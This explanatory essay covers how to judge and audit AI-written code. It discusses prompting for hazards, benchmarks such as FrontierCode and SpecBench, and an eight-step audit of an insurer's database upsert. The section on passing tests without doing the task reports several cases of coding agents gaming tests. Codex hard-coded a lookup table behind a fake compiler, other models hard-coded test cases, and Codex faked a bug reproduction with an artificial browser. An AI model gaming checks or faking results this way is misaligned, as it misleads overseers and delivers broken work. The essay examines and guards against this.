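Every task in Li's main experiment ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that an immediate check could resolve. Most of the increase came from weaker models, which went from 29 to 51 percent. The frontier models went from 4 to 7 percent, so they mostly avoided duplicates on these faults even without the instruction.

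### Naming the hazard

In these studies, strong models often add the protection only when somebody names the hazard. Research on security has found the same pattern. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write 28 web backends with and without a list of security requirements that a tool had selected from Farinha's own manual. With the list, the share of working programs that withstood every test attack rose from 65 to 86 percent. However, the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, partly because the stricter code rejected inputs that the tests expected it to accept, such as a very short password. The number that both worked and withstood every attack rose only from 17 to 18.

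Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, tested five models on code that describes computer chips, where a typical unstated requirement is to erase a secret from memory after use. The models passed 73 to 79 percent of the functional tests but 14 to 35 percent of the security tests. Naming the relevant weakness raised the average security pass rate from 23 to 59 percent and lowered the average functional pass rate from 76 to 60 percent.

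The table compares how often the fault occurred in each study:

| Fault | Hazard unstated | Hazard stated | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash leaves data half-updated in the default mode (API models) | 26% | 6% | Mahmud and colleagues |
| The same (local models) | 50% | 37% | Mahmud and colleagues |
| SQL has no check for an undeclared rule | 60 of 60 | 4 of 60 | Kalumin and Deshpande |
| A test attack succeeds against a working backend | 35% | 14% | Farinha |
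| A chip design fails its security tests | 77% | 41% | Yang and colleagues |
| An agent repeats an action when an immediate check could have prevented it | 22% | 12% | Li |

The rows measure different things, so only the direction of change can be compared across them. The row on undeclared rules also overstates how much stating the hazard helped, because most of the checks were still open to race conditions.

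How much the requester has to know depends on the hazard. Yang and colleagues also asked the models to write a security analysis before the code, in a prompt that did not name any weakness. Security passes rose to 54 percent on average, nearly as high as when the prompt named the weakness. A requester could put that instruction in every prompt without knowing anything about chips. Vaguer hints, such as the sentence about production, help less.

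A general instruction works when the model already has the relevant knowledge, as it does for crashes, repeated messages and leaked secrets. But facts such as a limit of five advisees, or a married couple at the insurer sharing an email address, have to come from the data, the documentation or a person.

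## What passing tests say about generated code

In the crash tests of database code, every program the researchers judged unsafe had first worked in an ordinary run. Engineers and coding agents rely heavily on such runs, which they collect in a test suite, the set of tests a project runs after each change. When the suite passes, the program has given the expected results for the tested inputs on the machine that ran the tests.

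Suppose the insurer refunds part of the yearly premium when a customer cancels, and an agent writes this function and three tests for it:

```python
def refund(premium, days_left):
    return premium * days_left / 365

def test_refund():
    assert refund(730, 365) == 730
    assert refund(730, 73) == 146
    assert refund(730, 0) == 0
```

All three tests pass. But a one-year policy that includes 29 February lasts 366 days, so a customer who cancels it on the first day gets a $732 refund, $2 more than they paid. Nobody can test every input. If premiums go up to $10,000 in steps of one cent, there are about 367 million combinations of premium and days left. Someone has to pick the few likely to go wrong, which here means thinking of leap years.

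A change can also cause problems in untested parts of the codebase. For a $100 premium with ten days left, the function returns an unrounded number that begins 2.7397. If the accounting system works in whole cents, it might reject that number or round it differently from the system that pays the customer.

Most tests check only whether the code returns the expected result, so they don't measure its speed or its maintainability, meaning how easily someone can understand and change it later. If the agent copies the refund formula into four files instead of calling one function, every test still passes, but whoever corrects the leap-year fault has to find all four copies.

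### A database that gave the right answers slowly

Earlier in 2026, a blogger timed a rewrite of the database SQLite that a language model had produced in the programming language Rust. The rewrite passed its tests, but looking up rows by primary key took about 20,000 times as long as in SQLite. These two statements are enough to show the main cause:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, email TEXT);
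SELECT email FROM customers WHERE id = 700000;
```

SQLite keeps a table's rows in a tree, sorted by an internal row number called `rowid`. Declaring a column as `INTEGER PRIMARY KEY` makes it another name for that row number, so SQLite can find customer 700000 by searching the tree. Each comparison rules out about half of the remaining rows.

The rewrite could search its tree too. However, its query planner, the component that decides how to find rows, recognised the built-in name `rowid` but not the declared name `id`. It treated `id` as an ordinary column, so the rewrite checked every row in the table. Smaller inefficiencies slowed the lookups further.

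The difference grows with the table:

| Rows in the table | Comparisons in a tree search | Rows read in a full scan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 7 | 100 |
| 10,000 | about 14 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 1,000,000 |

Both methods find the same customer, so a test that checks only the answer passes either way. To catch the fault, someone has to time lookups in a large table, or read the planner's code and know that SQLite treats `id` as the row number. SQLite has a great many small rules like this, and a rewrite can copy its overall design faithfully and still miss this one.

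### Maintainers review code that passed its tests

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 pull requests written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project. The four came from three projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, which runs tests.

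The changes were attempts to fix issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Its automated grader accepts a change that passes the tests for that problem. METR sent the maintainers the changes that the grader had accepted. It also sent 31 that the grader had rejected, to check how often the grader rejected good work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

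Maintainers disagree with one another about what to merge, and they sometimes change their minds. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

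When maintainers asked for changes, they chose a main reason:

- *Code quality*: the code was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- *Breaking other code*: the change solved the problem but damaged something else in the project.
- *Core functionality*: the change had bugs or did not solve the reported problem.

The last of these is the most serious for anyone relying on tests, because the code had passed tests written for that problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader more often than its predecessor but also had more changes rejected for core functionality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

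These models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the one-half figure is out of date as a measure of current agents. METR also warns against reading it as a limit on what those older models could do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can read the comments on a rejected change and try again. METR thinks better prompting could have fixed many of the problems with quality and conventions.

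Some features of the study favoured the agents. For instance, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add. On the other hand, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR compared only the leading models of each period.

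### Grading code as a maintainer would

The software company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's experiments as evidence that earlier benchmarks reward the wrong thing. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which agents score well.

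More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark, because the agent is supposed to infer some of what the maintainer wants. The grading combines several kinds of check:

| Property | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs tests that the agent has not seen, and adapts them with a language model if the agent chose different names |
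| Nothing else breaks, and the project still builds | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change stays within the task | Limits which files and how many lines it may touch |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | Has a language model read it against the maintainer's written criteria |

Each task has "blockers", faults that would make its maintainer refuse to merge a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

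One task shows how a change can behave correctly and still fail. The agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ program and use it for every warning. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "You are opting in...\n";
std::cerr << "The only legit use case...\n";
```

`LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so the user sees the right text. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of the warning will go to the file, and the rest, which is written directly to `std::cerr`, will stay on the screen. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function and made this a blocker.

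When Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on "Diamond", the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4 percent. It scored 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest and 51.8 percent on all 150, so a FrontierCode score means little unless one knows which tasks it covers. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* soon reported 29.3 percent for Claude Fable 5, more than double Opus 4.8's 13.4 percent.

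Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces larger tasks from more projects, with 43 percent more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Cognition ran the same models on the new version and on version 1.1, its predecessor:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
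|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had used version 1.1 to advertise its new model as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64 percent lower cost. On version 2.0, published nearly seven weeks later, SWE-2 lost more than half its score. Cognition deserves credit for publishing this drop, which is some reason to think the new version isn't tilted towards the company's own products.

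Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest version 2.0 score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1 percent. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports 42.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. Fable did worse at its maximum effort than one setting below, at an average cost of $44.70 per task, so thinking for longer doesn't reliably help.

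The 49.1 percent figure is an average score, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. If an agent attempts a task five times, clears every blocker three times with a score of 80 percent each, and scores zero twice for failing a blocker, its average is 48 percent, even though three of its five changes were good enough to merge. The share of changes that clear every blocker is always at least as high as the average score, because no change can score above 100 percent.

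FrontierCode may also be stricter than real maintainers. In 80 percent of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the merged versions, including a security hole that tests and human review had missed. Cognition reported the hole to the project.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Agents keep revising their code until the tests pass, so a fault that makes no test fail can survive every round. In the extreme case, an agent writes code that recognises the test inputs:

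```python
def refund(premium, days_left):
    answers = {(730, 365): 730, (730, 73): 146, (730, 0): 0}
    return answers[(premium, days_left)]
```

This version passes the same three tests as the real function but crashes for every other customer. Researchers call this behaviour "reward hacking", because the model gets the reward, here a passing test, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

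*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and working software. It gave agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. A hidden set of tests combined those features, as the written specification required. All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones.

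The most blatant case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up answers in that table, so it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same session, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The program directing the work kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, which was the lookup table.

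Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this. Far more often, an agent built each feature separately and never connected them. One generated SQL database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and it could group rows, but it failed when a query grouped the result of a join, because the grouping code couldn't handle the joined columns. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, but much of it looks more like ordinary unfinished work.

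The gap tended to grow with program size. It was smaller for stronger models, but even the best had one. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. The agents used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the best available.

Models special-case tests much more often when an honest solution might not pass. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three commercial coding agents and found that they hard-coded test cases 0 to 2.1 percent of the time on clearly specified problems, but 22 to 44 percent of the time on ambiguous ones, where a reasonable solution might not match the tests.

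*ImpossibleBench* (2025) used tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *EvilGenie*, by contrast, found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. Both results can be right, because a stronger model has less need to cheat on a problem it can solve but may be better at finding a way to cheat on one it can't.

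Telling a model not to cheat helps somewhat. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent when the prompt discouraged cheating. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. Impossible problems are rare in practice, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday coding. But people often write ambiguous requests, usually without realising it.

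Agents could take a related shortcut on FrontierCode by looking up the solutions, which may be online because the tasks come from public projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an attempt scores zero if the graders find that the agent did this.

### When the same model writes the tests

In these experiments, somebody other than the agent wrote the tests. In everyday work, the agent often writes both the code and the tests, so it has much less need to special-case them, because it can choose tests that its code already passes. This can happen without any cheating, since a model that leaves leap years out of the refund function will probably leave them out of the tests too.

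Tests can even protect a fault. Ortiz might ask the agent to "add more tests for refunds". If the agent runs the existing function and records what it returns, the suite could end up with this line:

```python
assert refund(730, 366) == 732
```

An engineer who later corrects the formula will see this test fail, and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

FrontierCode requires an agent's tests to fail on the old code, which catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. The rule wouldn't catch this one, because any test that called `refund` would have failed before the agent wrote the function, even a test with wrong expected values. A test provides independent evidence only if its expected result comes from somewhere other than the code, such as the insurer's policy terms. A model can also get the expected result from those terms, provided someone gives it the terms or it looks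 them up.

Agent-written tests are still useful for catching code that doesn't match the model's plan and for warning later agents that an edit has changed existing behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that the plan was right.

### What a requester would notice

The crudest way of gaming tests is also the easiest to catch by using the program. Someone who tried the lookup-table compiler on a program of their own would see it fail at once, without reading a line of it. Other defects are harder to see:

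| Defect | Would a requester notice it in use? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The code handles only the test inputs | Yes, on the first real input | Reading the code, or new tests |
| Features work alone but not together | Usually, once they try the combination | Tests that combine features |
| The refund is $2 too high in a leap year | Only by cancelling on the right day and checking the sum | Reading the formula, or a test with 366 days |
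| The change breaks another part of the system | Perhaps not, if other people use that part | That part's tests, or reading the code that depends on the change |
| Lookups scan the whole table | Only as slowness, once the table is large | Timing lookups in a large table, or reading how the database finds the row |
| Some warnings bypass the new function | No | Reading the code |

Whether requesters notice a defect in the middle rows depends on how much they know about the subject. Ortiz, who has worked in insurance, could well think of leap years and wouldn't need to know any Python to ask what happens to a 366-day policy. A claims handler is less likely to ask how a query planner treats an integer primary key. If the website becomes slow, Ortiz can report it, but the cause might be the network, the server, the old claims system or the query, and someone has to measure each to find out.

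Poor maintainability is different because the program can work perfectly today. The requester notices the problem later, when a small request takes the agent a long time or breaks something that used to work. By then, other code may depend on the part that needs changing.

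## How to audit generated code, step by step

An audit has to find faults that neither a demonstration nor a passing test suite reveals. Suppose that Ortiz's first upsert, which matched customers by email address, ran for a month before a claims handler noticed duplicate customers. An agent has now opened a pull request with the corrected table and statement, which identify a customer by broker and reference number. Ortiz and an engineer audit it in eight steps:

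| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the rule | The request and the brokers' answers | A short list of checkable rules | The business, and how messages go wrong |
| 2. List every path that writes to the table | The code and the database's permissions | A list of programs and people | The company's systems |
| 3. Check the schema | The rules and the live table definition | The rules that nothing enforces | Database constraints |
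| 4. Read the statement and its transaction | The code, its caller and the connection settings | Faults, and suspicions to test | SQL and transactions |
| 5. Run the tests | The rules and a disposable database | Passes, or an example that fails | How to test overlapping operations |
| 6. Test the tests | The tests and a deliberately broken program | Evidence that each test can fail | Which line prevents which fault |
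| 7. Look for existing damage | The rules and a copy of the live data | A list of suspect records | SQL to find them, the business to repair them |
| 8. Watch after release | Live counts, errors and complaints | Early warnings | Operations, and what normal numbers look like |

The order matters because the tests depend on the rules. But later steps often reveal a rule nobody wrote down, as happens twice in this example.

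### Step 1: write down the rule

Ortiz already has the brokers' answers about reference numbers, version numbers and blanks. The engineer also asks what their systems do when a message gets no reply. From all this they write four rules:

1. A broker and its reference number identify one customer, who has one row.
2. The message with the highest version number wins, but a blank never erases a stored detail.
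3. Handling the same message again changes nothing.
4. Each credit counts exactly once.

These rules are precise enough for a program to check, unlike "save the customer". In Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026, first published by O'Reilly), Markus Eisele argues that such precision can save effort. Someone who starts from a vague prompt has to judge whether the result is right, then judge it again after every correction, while a test checks the same condition each time. Eisele thinks detailed specifications quickly become worth writing for predictable work, such as saving records and moving data between systems, but less so for exploratory work. An upsert is clearly predictable work.

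This step misses anything nobody thinks to ask about. Eisele warns that even careful specifications can cover the normal case but omit retries and partial failures. One remedy is to have one agent draft the smallest workable specification and another look for ways that code "could pass the written criteria while still violating the intent".

Agreement among several models doesn't settle what the rule should be. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe six agents, running on four models, that each built a component for allowing or denying requests from the same vague description. Their programs produced the same results on a test sequence of 22 events because the models shared conventions, but nobody had decided whether those conventions were what the component's users needed.

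### Step 2: list every path that writes to the table

The engineer asks an agent to search the codebase for every write to the customers table, then checks the database's own list of accounts with permission to write to it. Between them, these turn up five paths:

- the program that handles brokers' messages
- the nightly file import
- the website form where customers edit their contact details
- a screen where call-centre staff correct records
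- the migration that will move existing customers into the new table

No rule covers changes made through the website form. Ben changes his phone number on the website on Monday. On Tuesday his broker sends a new version of his record because his email address has changed, but it still has his old phone number. Its version number is higher than the stored one, so the upsert replaces the new phone number with the old one. The upsert followed rule 2, but that rule covers only brokers' messages.

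Ortiz decides that a number the customer enters takes priority. The engineer moves those numbers to a separate column that brokers' messages never change.

The search can still miss writes by an administrator who types SQL by hand or by a program in another repository that shares a database account. The permissions show which accounts can write to the table, but somebody has to know who and what uses each account.

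### Step 3: check that the schema enforces the rule

The engineer reads the table definition from the live database, because a migration file shows only what somebody intended. After this release, the engineer will compare the two again. For now, the proposed schema enforces only part of the specification:

| Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| One row per broker and reference number | The unique constraint, with both columns `NOT NULL` |
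| Each credit counts once | A primary key stops a program recording a credit twice, but nothing makes a program record it |
| The highest version wins | Only the last line of the upsert |
| A blank never erases a detail | Only `COALESCE` in the upsert |

A rule in the schema also applies to code that hasn't been written yet. Six months from now, someone might ask an agent for a tool that imports a new broker's customers, and run it without anyone reading the code. If the tool uses a plain `INSERT` and runs twice, the unique constraint rejects the duplicate customers and the tool fails visibly. The tests for brokers' messages wouldn't catch the duplicates, because they never run the new tool.

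The version rule has no such protection, so the same tool could overwrite new details with old ones without causing an error. The engineer could add a trigger, a small function the database runs on every update, to reject any update that lowers the version number.

Later code could also remove the constraint. In PostgreSQL an ordinary account can't alter a table it doesn't own, so the insurer can run its programs under accounts that don't own the tables. Migrations still need an account that owns them, so they are a good place to require a human reviewer.

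This step can miss a constraint on the wrong columns. For example, requiring every email address to be unique is wrong if a married couple share one, but the rule looks sensible, and only the list from step 1 shows the mistake.

### Step 4: read the statement and its transaction boundaries

The engineer checks the upsert against the rules, one clause at a time. The conflict target should match rule 1, and the `SET` and `WHERE` clauses should match rule 2. The engineer then finds where each transaction begins and ends, since this code may be in a different file. In the crash experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, the same refund function was safe under one connection setting and paid twice under another, so the engineer also has to read the code that opens the connection.

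Suppose the program sends new customers a welcome email before it commits the transaction. If the commit fails and the broker retries, the customer gets two emails, but a test that compares only database rows would still pass. An engineer who knows that a rollback can't recall an email will spot the problem quickly and can send the email after the commit instead. But then a crash just after the commit means the customer gets no email. A more reliable design records the email as a job in the same transaction and sends it later with an idempotency key.

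An engineer reading the code can miss an order of events they didn't imagine, or SQL that a library generates at run time. Logging the statements the database receives helps catch the SQL. Allspaw (2026) argues in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* that an experienced reviewer's confusion is itself a finding, because it means the code is too complex, has the wrong abstraction or doesn't make its purpose clear.

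### Step 5: run the tests

The tests below use a disposable instance of the database software used in production. `save` calls the program's real message-handling code. `snapshot` copies the customers and applied credits, leaving out generated ids.

**Two sessions at once.**

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    m = message(broker 1, new reference number, version 1, "Dev")
    open sessions A and B, and hold both at a starting gate
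    open the gate: A runs save(m) while B runs save(m)
    wait for both to finish
    assert neither reported an error
    assert number of rows for m's broker and reference == 1
```

The repetition matters because two sessions released together may still not overlap. If they overlap harmfully in 1 percent of attempts, a single attempt will miss the fault 99 percent of the time, a hundred attempts will miss it 37 percent of the time, and a thousand will almost never miss it. If the code reads before it writes, the engineer can also add a pause between the two steps, which makes the overlap nearly certain. Each session needs its own database connection. Many test frameworks run a whole test inside one transaction, which prevents the sessions from colliding as they would in production.

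**The same event twice.**

```
for m in [a customer message, a $20 credit]:
    reset(); create the customer
    save(m); once = snapshot()
    save(m); assert snapshot() == once
```

**Events in shuffled order.**

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    history = versions 1 to 5 of one customer with random details,
              and two $20 credits
    reset(); deliver(history); expected = snapshot()
    reset(); deliver(shuffle(history))
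    assert snapshot() == expected
    assert the customer's credit == 40
```

`deliver` sends a refused message again later, as a broker's system would, because a credit can arrive before the message that creates its customer.

This test finds another missing rule. The random details sometimes include a phone number in version 1 and a blank in version 2. If the messages arrive in order, `COALESCE` keeps the number, but if version 2 arrives first, the program stores no number and then ignores version 1 as out of date. The test fails because the final state depends on the order of arrival.

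The brokers had said that a blank means they never had the detail. If that were true, this history would be impossible, and the engineer could stop the test from generating it. Ortiz asks again and learns that one broker sends a blank when a customer asks it to delete their number. The highest version should therefore determine every field, including blank ones. Numbers from the website now have their own column, so `COALESCE` no longer protects anything and the engineer removes it.

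**A crash between writes.**

```
for each point in the credit code: before the first write,
    after each write, and after the commit
    reset(); create Ana with $0 of credit
    run save(a $20 credit for Ana) and kill the program at that point
    run save(the same credit) again
    assert Ana's credit == 20
```

During the test, the program should connect to the database exactly as it does in production. If another program might reuse the code, the engineer runs the test in both transaction modes.

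All four tests can miss bugs in situations they never create. If every message comes from one broker, for instance, the tests can't reveal whether two brokers can overwrite each other's records. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu finds that models are poor at choosing what to vary. Luu has had models write fuzzers, programs that generate many random tests. For most projects these find real and often serious bugs within minutes, but they omit basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry. Here the engineer would tell the agent to vary the broker, the order, the blanks, and whether two customers share an email address, and to combine all of these.

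### Where the expected results come from

The four tests take their expected results from the rules. If an agent took the expected results from the code instead, and the code was an upsert with no version check, its test would treat an out-of-date phone number as correct, like the test that expected a $732 refund. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, which lowered the share of faults they detected from 25 to about 14 percent. Such tests also raise the project's coverage figures, because they run the faulty lines.

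Models can write checks from a description of what the code should do. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models written requirements for ten real bugs in one Java library, without the source code. The models' checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with what the program did. The sample is small, and a person wrote each requirement after seeing the bug and its fix, which presumably made the requirements unusually relevant.

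Without a specification or code, a model infers the expected behavior from similar programs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, points out that these inferences can be wrong without any sign of it. For example, a model would probably infer that there should be one row per email address, because most websites work that way.

Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* recommends defining the checks before the agent writes the code, so that nobody can fit them to the code afterward. An agent can still write the tests, as long as the engineer confirms that each assertion matches one of the rules.

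### Step 6: test the tests

A test that can't fail is worthless, and it looks the same as a good one when it passes. The engineer therefore breaks the program on purpose, one fault at a time, and confirms that the right test fails for the right reason:

| Deliberate fault | Test that must fail | What it should find |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the primary key on applied credits | Same event twice | $40 of credit instead of $20 |
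| Delete the upsert's version check | Shuffled order | Old details in the final record |
| Turn on autocommit and remove `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` | Crash between writes | $0 of credit instead of $20 |
| Drop the unique constraint and restore Ortiz's first upsert | Two sessions at once | Two rows for one customer |

The last fault requires both dropping the unique constraint and restoring the old look-then-insert code. If the engineer drops only the constraint, PostgreSQL rejects the corrected upsert because its conflict target no longer matches a unique index. The test then fails with an error on the first message, which doesn't show that it can detect a duplicate. With both changes, the two sessions can each insert a row, and the count reaches two.

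Programmers use the same idea when fixing bugs. *Bring Receipts* (Grebenyuk, 2026) requires agents to reproduce a bug on a version without the fix, and to stop if they can't. If the logic is testable, they must also supply tests that fail without the fix.

Somebody should run at least one of these checks independently of the agent. In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex which change had introduced a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the feature working before a particular change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce this by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. That was a much older model, but rerunning a test takes very little effort.

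This step shows only that the tests detect the faults somebody planted. It can't reveal a missing rule.

### Step 7: look for damage already in stored data

Correct code doesn't repair the month of records that the old upsert wrote. The engineer searches a copy of the old table:

```sql
SELECT lower(trim(email)) AS address, count(*), array_agg(id) AS ids
FROM old_customers
WHERE email IS NOT NULL
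GROUP BY lower(trim(email))
HAVING count(*) > 1;
```

This lists every email address that appears in more than one row, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. Some of those rows are duplicates and others belong to married couples who share an address, so Ortiz's colleagues have to check names and policies before merging any rows. Customers without an email address need a separate search by name and phone number.

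Overwritten details are harder to find, because the damaged row looks normal. The engineer can ask each broker for a complete export and compare it with the table, or check old backups. For credits, each broker's list of awards shows how much the insurer should have added. Some losses will leave no trace in any of these records. For example, a customer might enter a phone number on the website, and a broker's message might overwrite it an hour later.

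### Step 8: watch after release

The insurer starts with one small broker and adds the others over the following weeks. Every night a program reruns the searches from step 7 on the new table and compares the number of customers with each broker's own count. It also counts repeated messages, skipped versions and database errors. If a broker that usually repeats 250 messages a day repeats none, the counter may have broken.

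Waiting for complaints is much slower. Luu compared major incidents at work with the resulting support tickets and found that a typical incident affected about 200 users for each ticket. At that rate, an insurer creating 25 duplicates a day would wait about eight days for its first complaint. The wait would probably be longer, because those incidents stopped people from using the site or a feature, whereas a duplicate record may not inconvenience a customer until they make a claim.

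When monitoring finds a fault, the engineer adds its cause to the rules and tests. Luu has agents do something similar at work, turning support tickets into fixes and new tests. Monitoring misses anything nobody measures, and by the time it detects a fault, some customers' records are already wrong.

### How much of the code to read

In these eight steps, the engineer closely reads the table definition, the upsert and its transaction, and relies on tests to check much of the pull request. Practitioners disagree about whether that is enough.

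The toolmaker JetBrains worked with Lund University on a way to direct reviewers' attention. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with 17 practitioners, who named trust as the most dangerous problem in reviewing agents' work. Unlike a colleague, who can explain which part of a change was difficult, a model presents every line with the same confidence. It is therefore reasonable to read everything, but JetBrains acknowledges in *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) that this scales badly to larger changes.

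The proposed tool has three levels. The reviewer starts with an overview of the design, then looks at individual files marked by risk, and finally reads "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that only work together. In the insurer's pull request, the unique constraint and the upsert belong in one chunk because the upsert fails without the constraint. An AI "judge" marks suspicious areas, but its verdicts are also model output and can be wrong. The tool also estimates risk from history, treating a change to a rarely edited line as more dangerous. That would flag an edit to an old table definition, but it doesn't help with a new file, which has no history.

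In a survey of 43 practitioners, 63 percent expected the tool to make reviewing less work. The researchers had discarded another 54 responses as AI-generated. Respondents watched an animated demonstration but didn't review any code with the tool, so the survey shows that the idea appeals to them. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool helps reviewers find more faults.

Luu goes much further and is comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed. This confidence comes from working at Centaur, a processor company that Luu left in 2013. Engineers there didn't review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests continuously, and roughly 80 percent of those machines generated and ran new random tests. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, far fewer than software companies that rely on review.

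Centaur had about one test engineer for every designer, though, and Luu estimates that testing took 55 percent of all effort. Its engineers stopped reading most code because specialists had put their knowledge into the tests. A team that drops review and asks a model to "write tests" would be copying Centaur's lack of review without the expertise behind its tests. Luu thinks the tests that models write by default are poor, and hasn't managed to build an automatic improvement loop that works without feedback from people or live use.

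Eisele takes a position between these two, arguing that executable checks should replace much of the repeated human judging, but that people still have to validate the specification and keep changes small enough to review. Eisele's follow-up article, *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* (2026), describes the goal as enough specification "to make correctness checkable".

Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, once advised developers to review every generated line. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Osmani now thinks the decision depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are easy for a web page. Undoing a faulty upsert can take weeks, but an engineer can read its statement and table definition in minutes, so those lines are worth reading even if one accepts most of Luu's argument. Tests would still find more of the faults that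 depend on order, such as the deleted phone number, than reading would, because few readers would think of that sequence.

### What formal verification adds

Even a thousand shuffled histories are a small sample of the possible ones. Formal verification proves mathematically that code meets its specification for every input the specification allows. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code generation, divides a verified program into three parts: the implementation, the specification and the proof. Software checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

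Dafny is a programming language built for this. A developer might use it to specify how the insurer merges a new record with a stored one:

```dafny
method Merge(stored: Customer, incoming: Customer)
  returns (result: Customer)
  ensures result.version >= stored.version
{
  result := stored;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires that merging never lowers the version number. Dafny can prove that this method always satisfies it. But the method is useless, because it ignores every incoming message. A stricter specification rules that out:

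```dafny
  ensures result == (if incoming.version > stored.version
                     then incoming else stored)
```

The proof now fails until somebody corrects the method. Once the proof succeeds, it covers every pair of records, including combinations that no test would generate. But if the number Ben typed into the website were still in the same column, code that met this specification would overwrite it. The proof can't show that the specification is wrong, so someone has to notice the error.

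Models have become useful for writing the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), models produced verified programs for 82.2 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 26.8 percent in Lean, a language used mainly for mathematics. The researchers expected the rate for Lean to improve significantly over the next two years. With *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's success on another set of Dafny proofs by 16 points, to 86 percent. Part of their system compares the program before and after the model adds the proof, so that the model can't change the program's logic to make it easier to prove.

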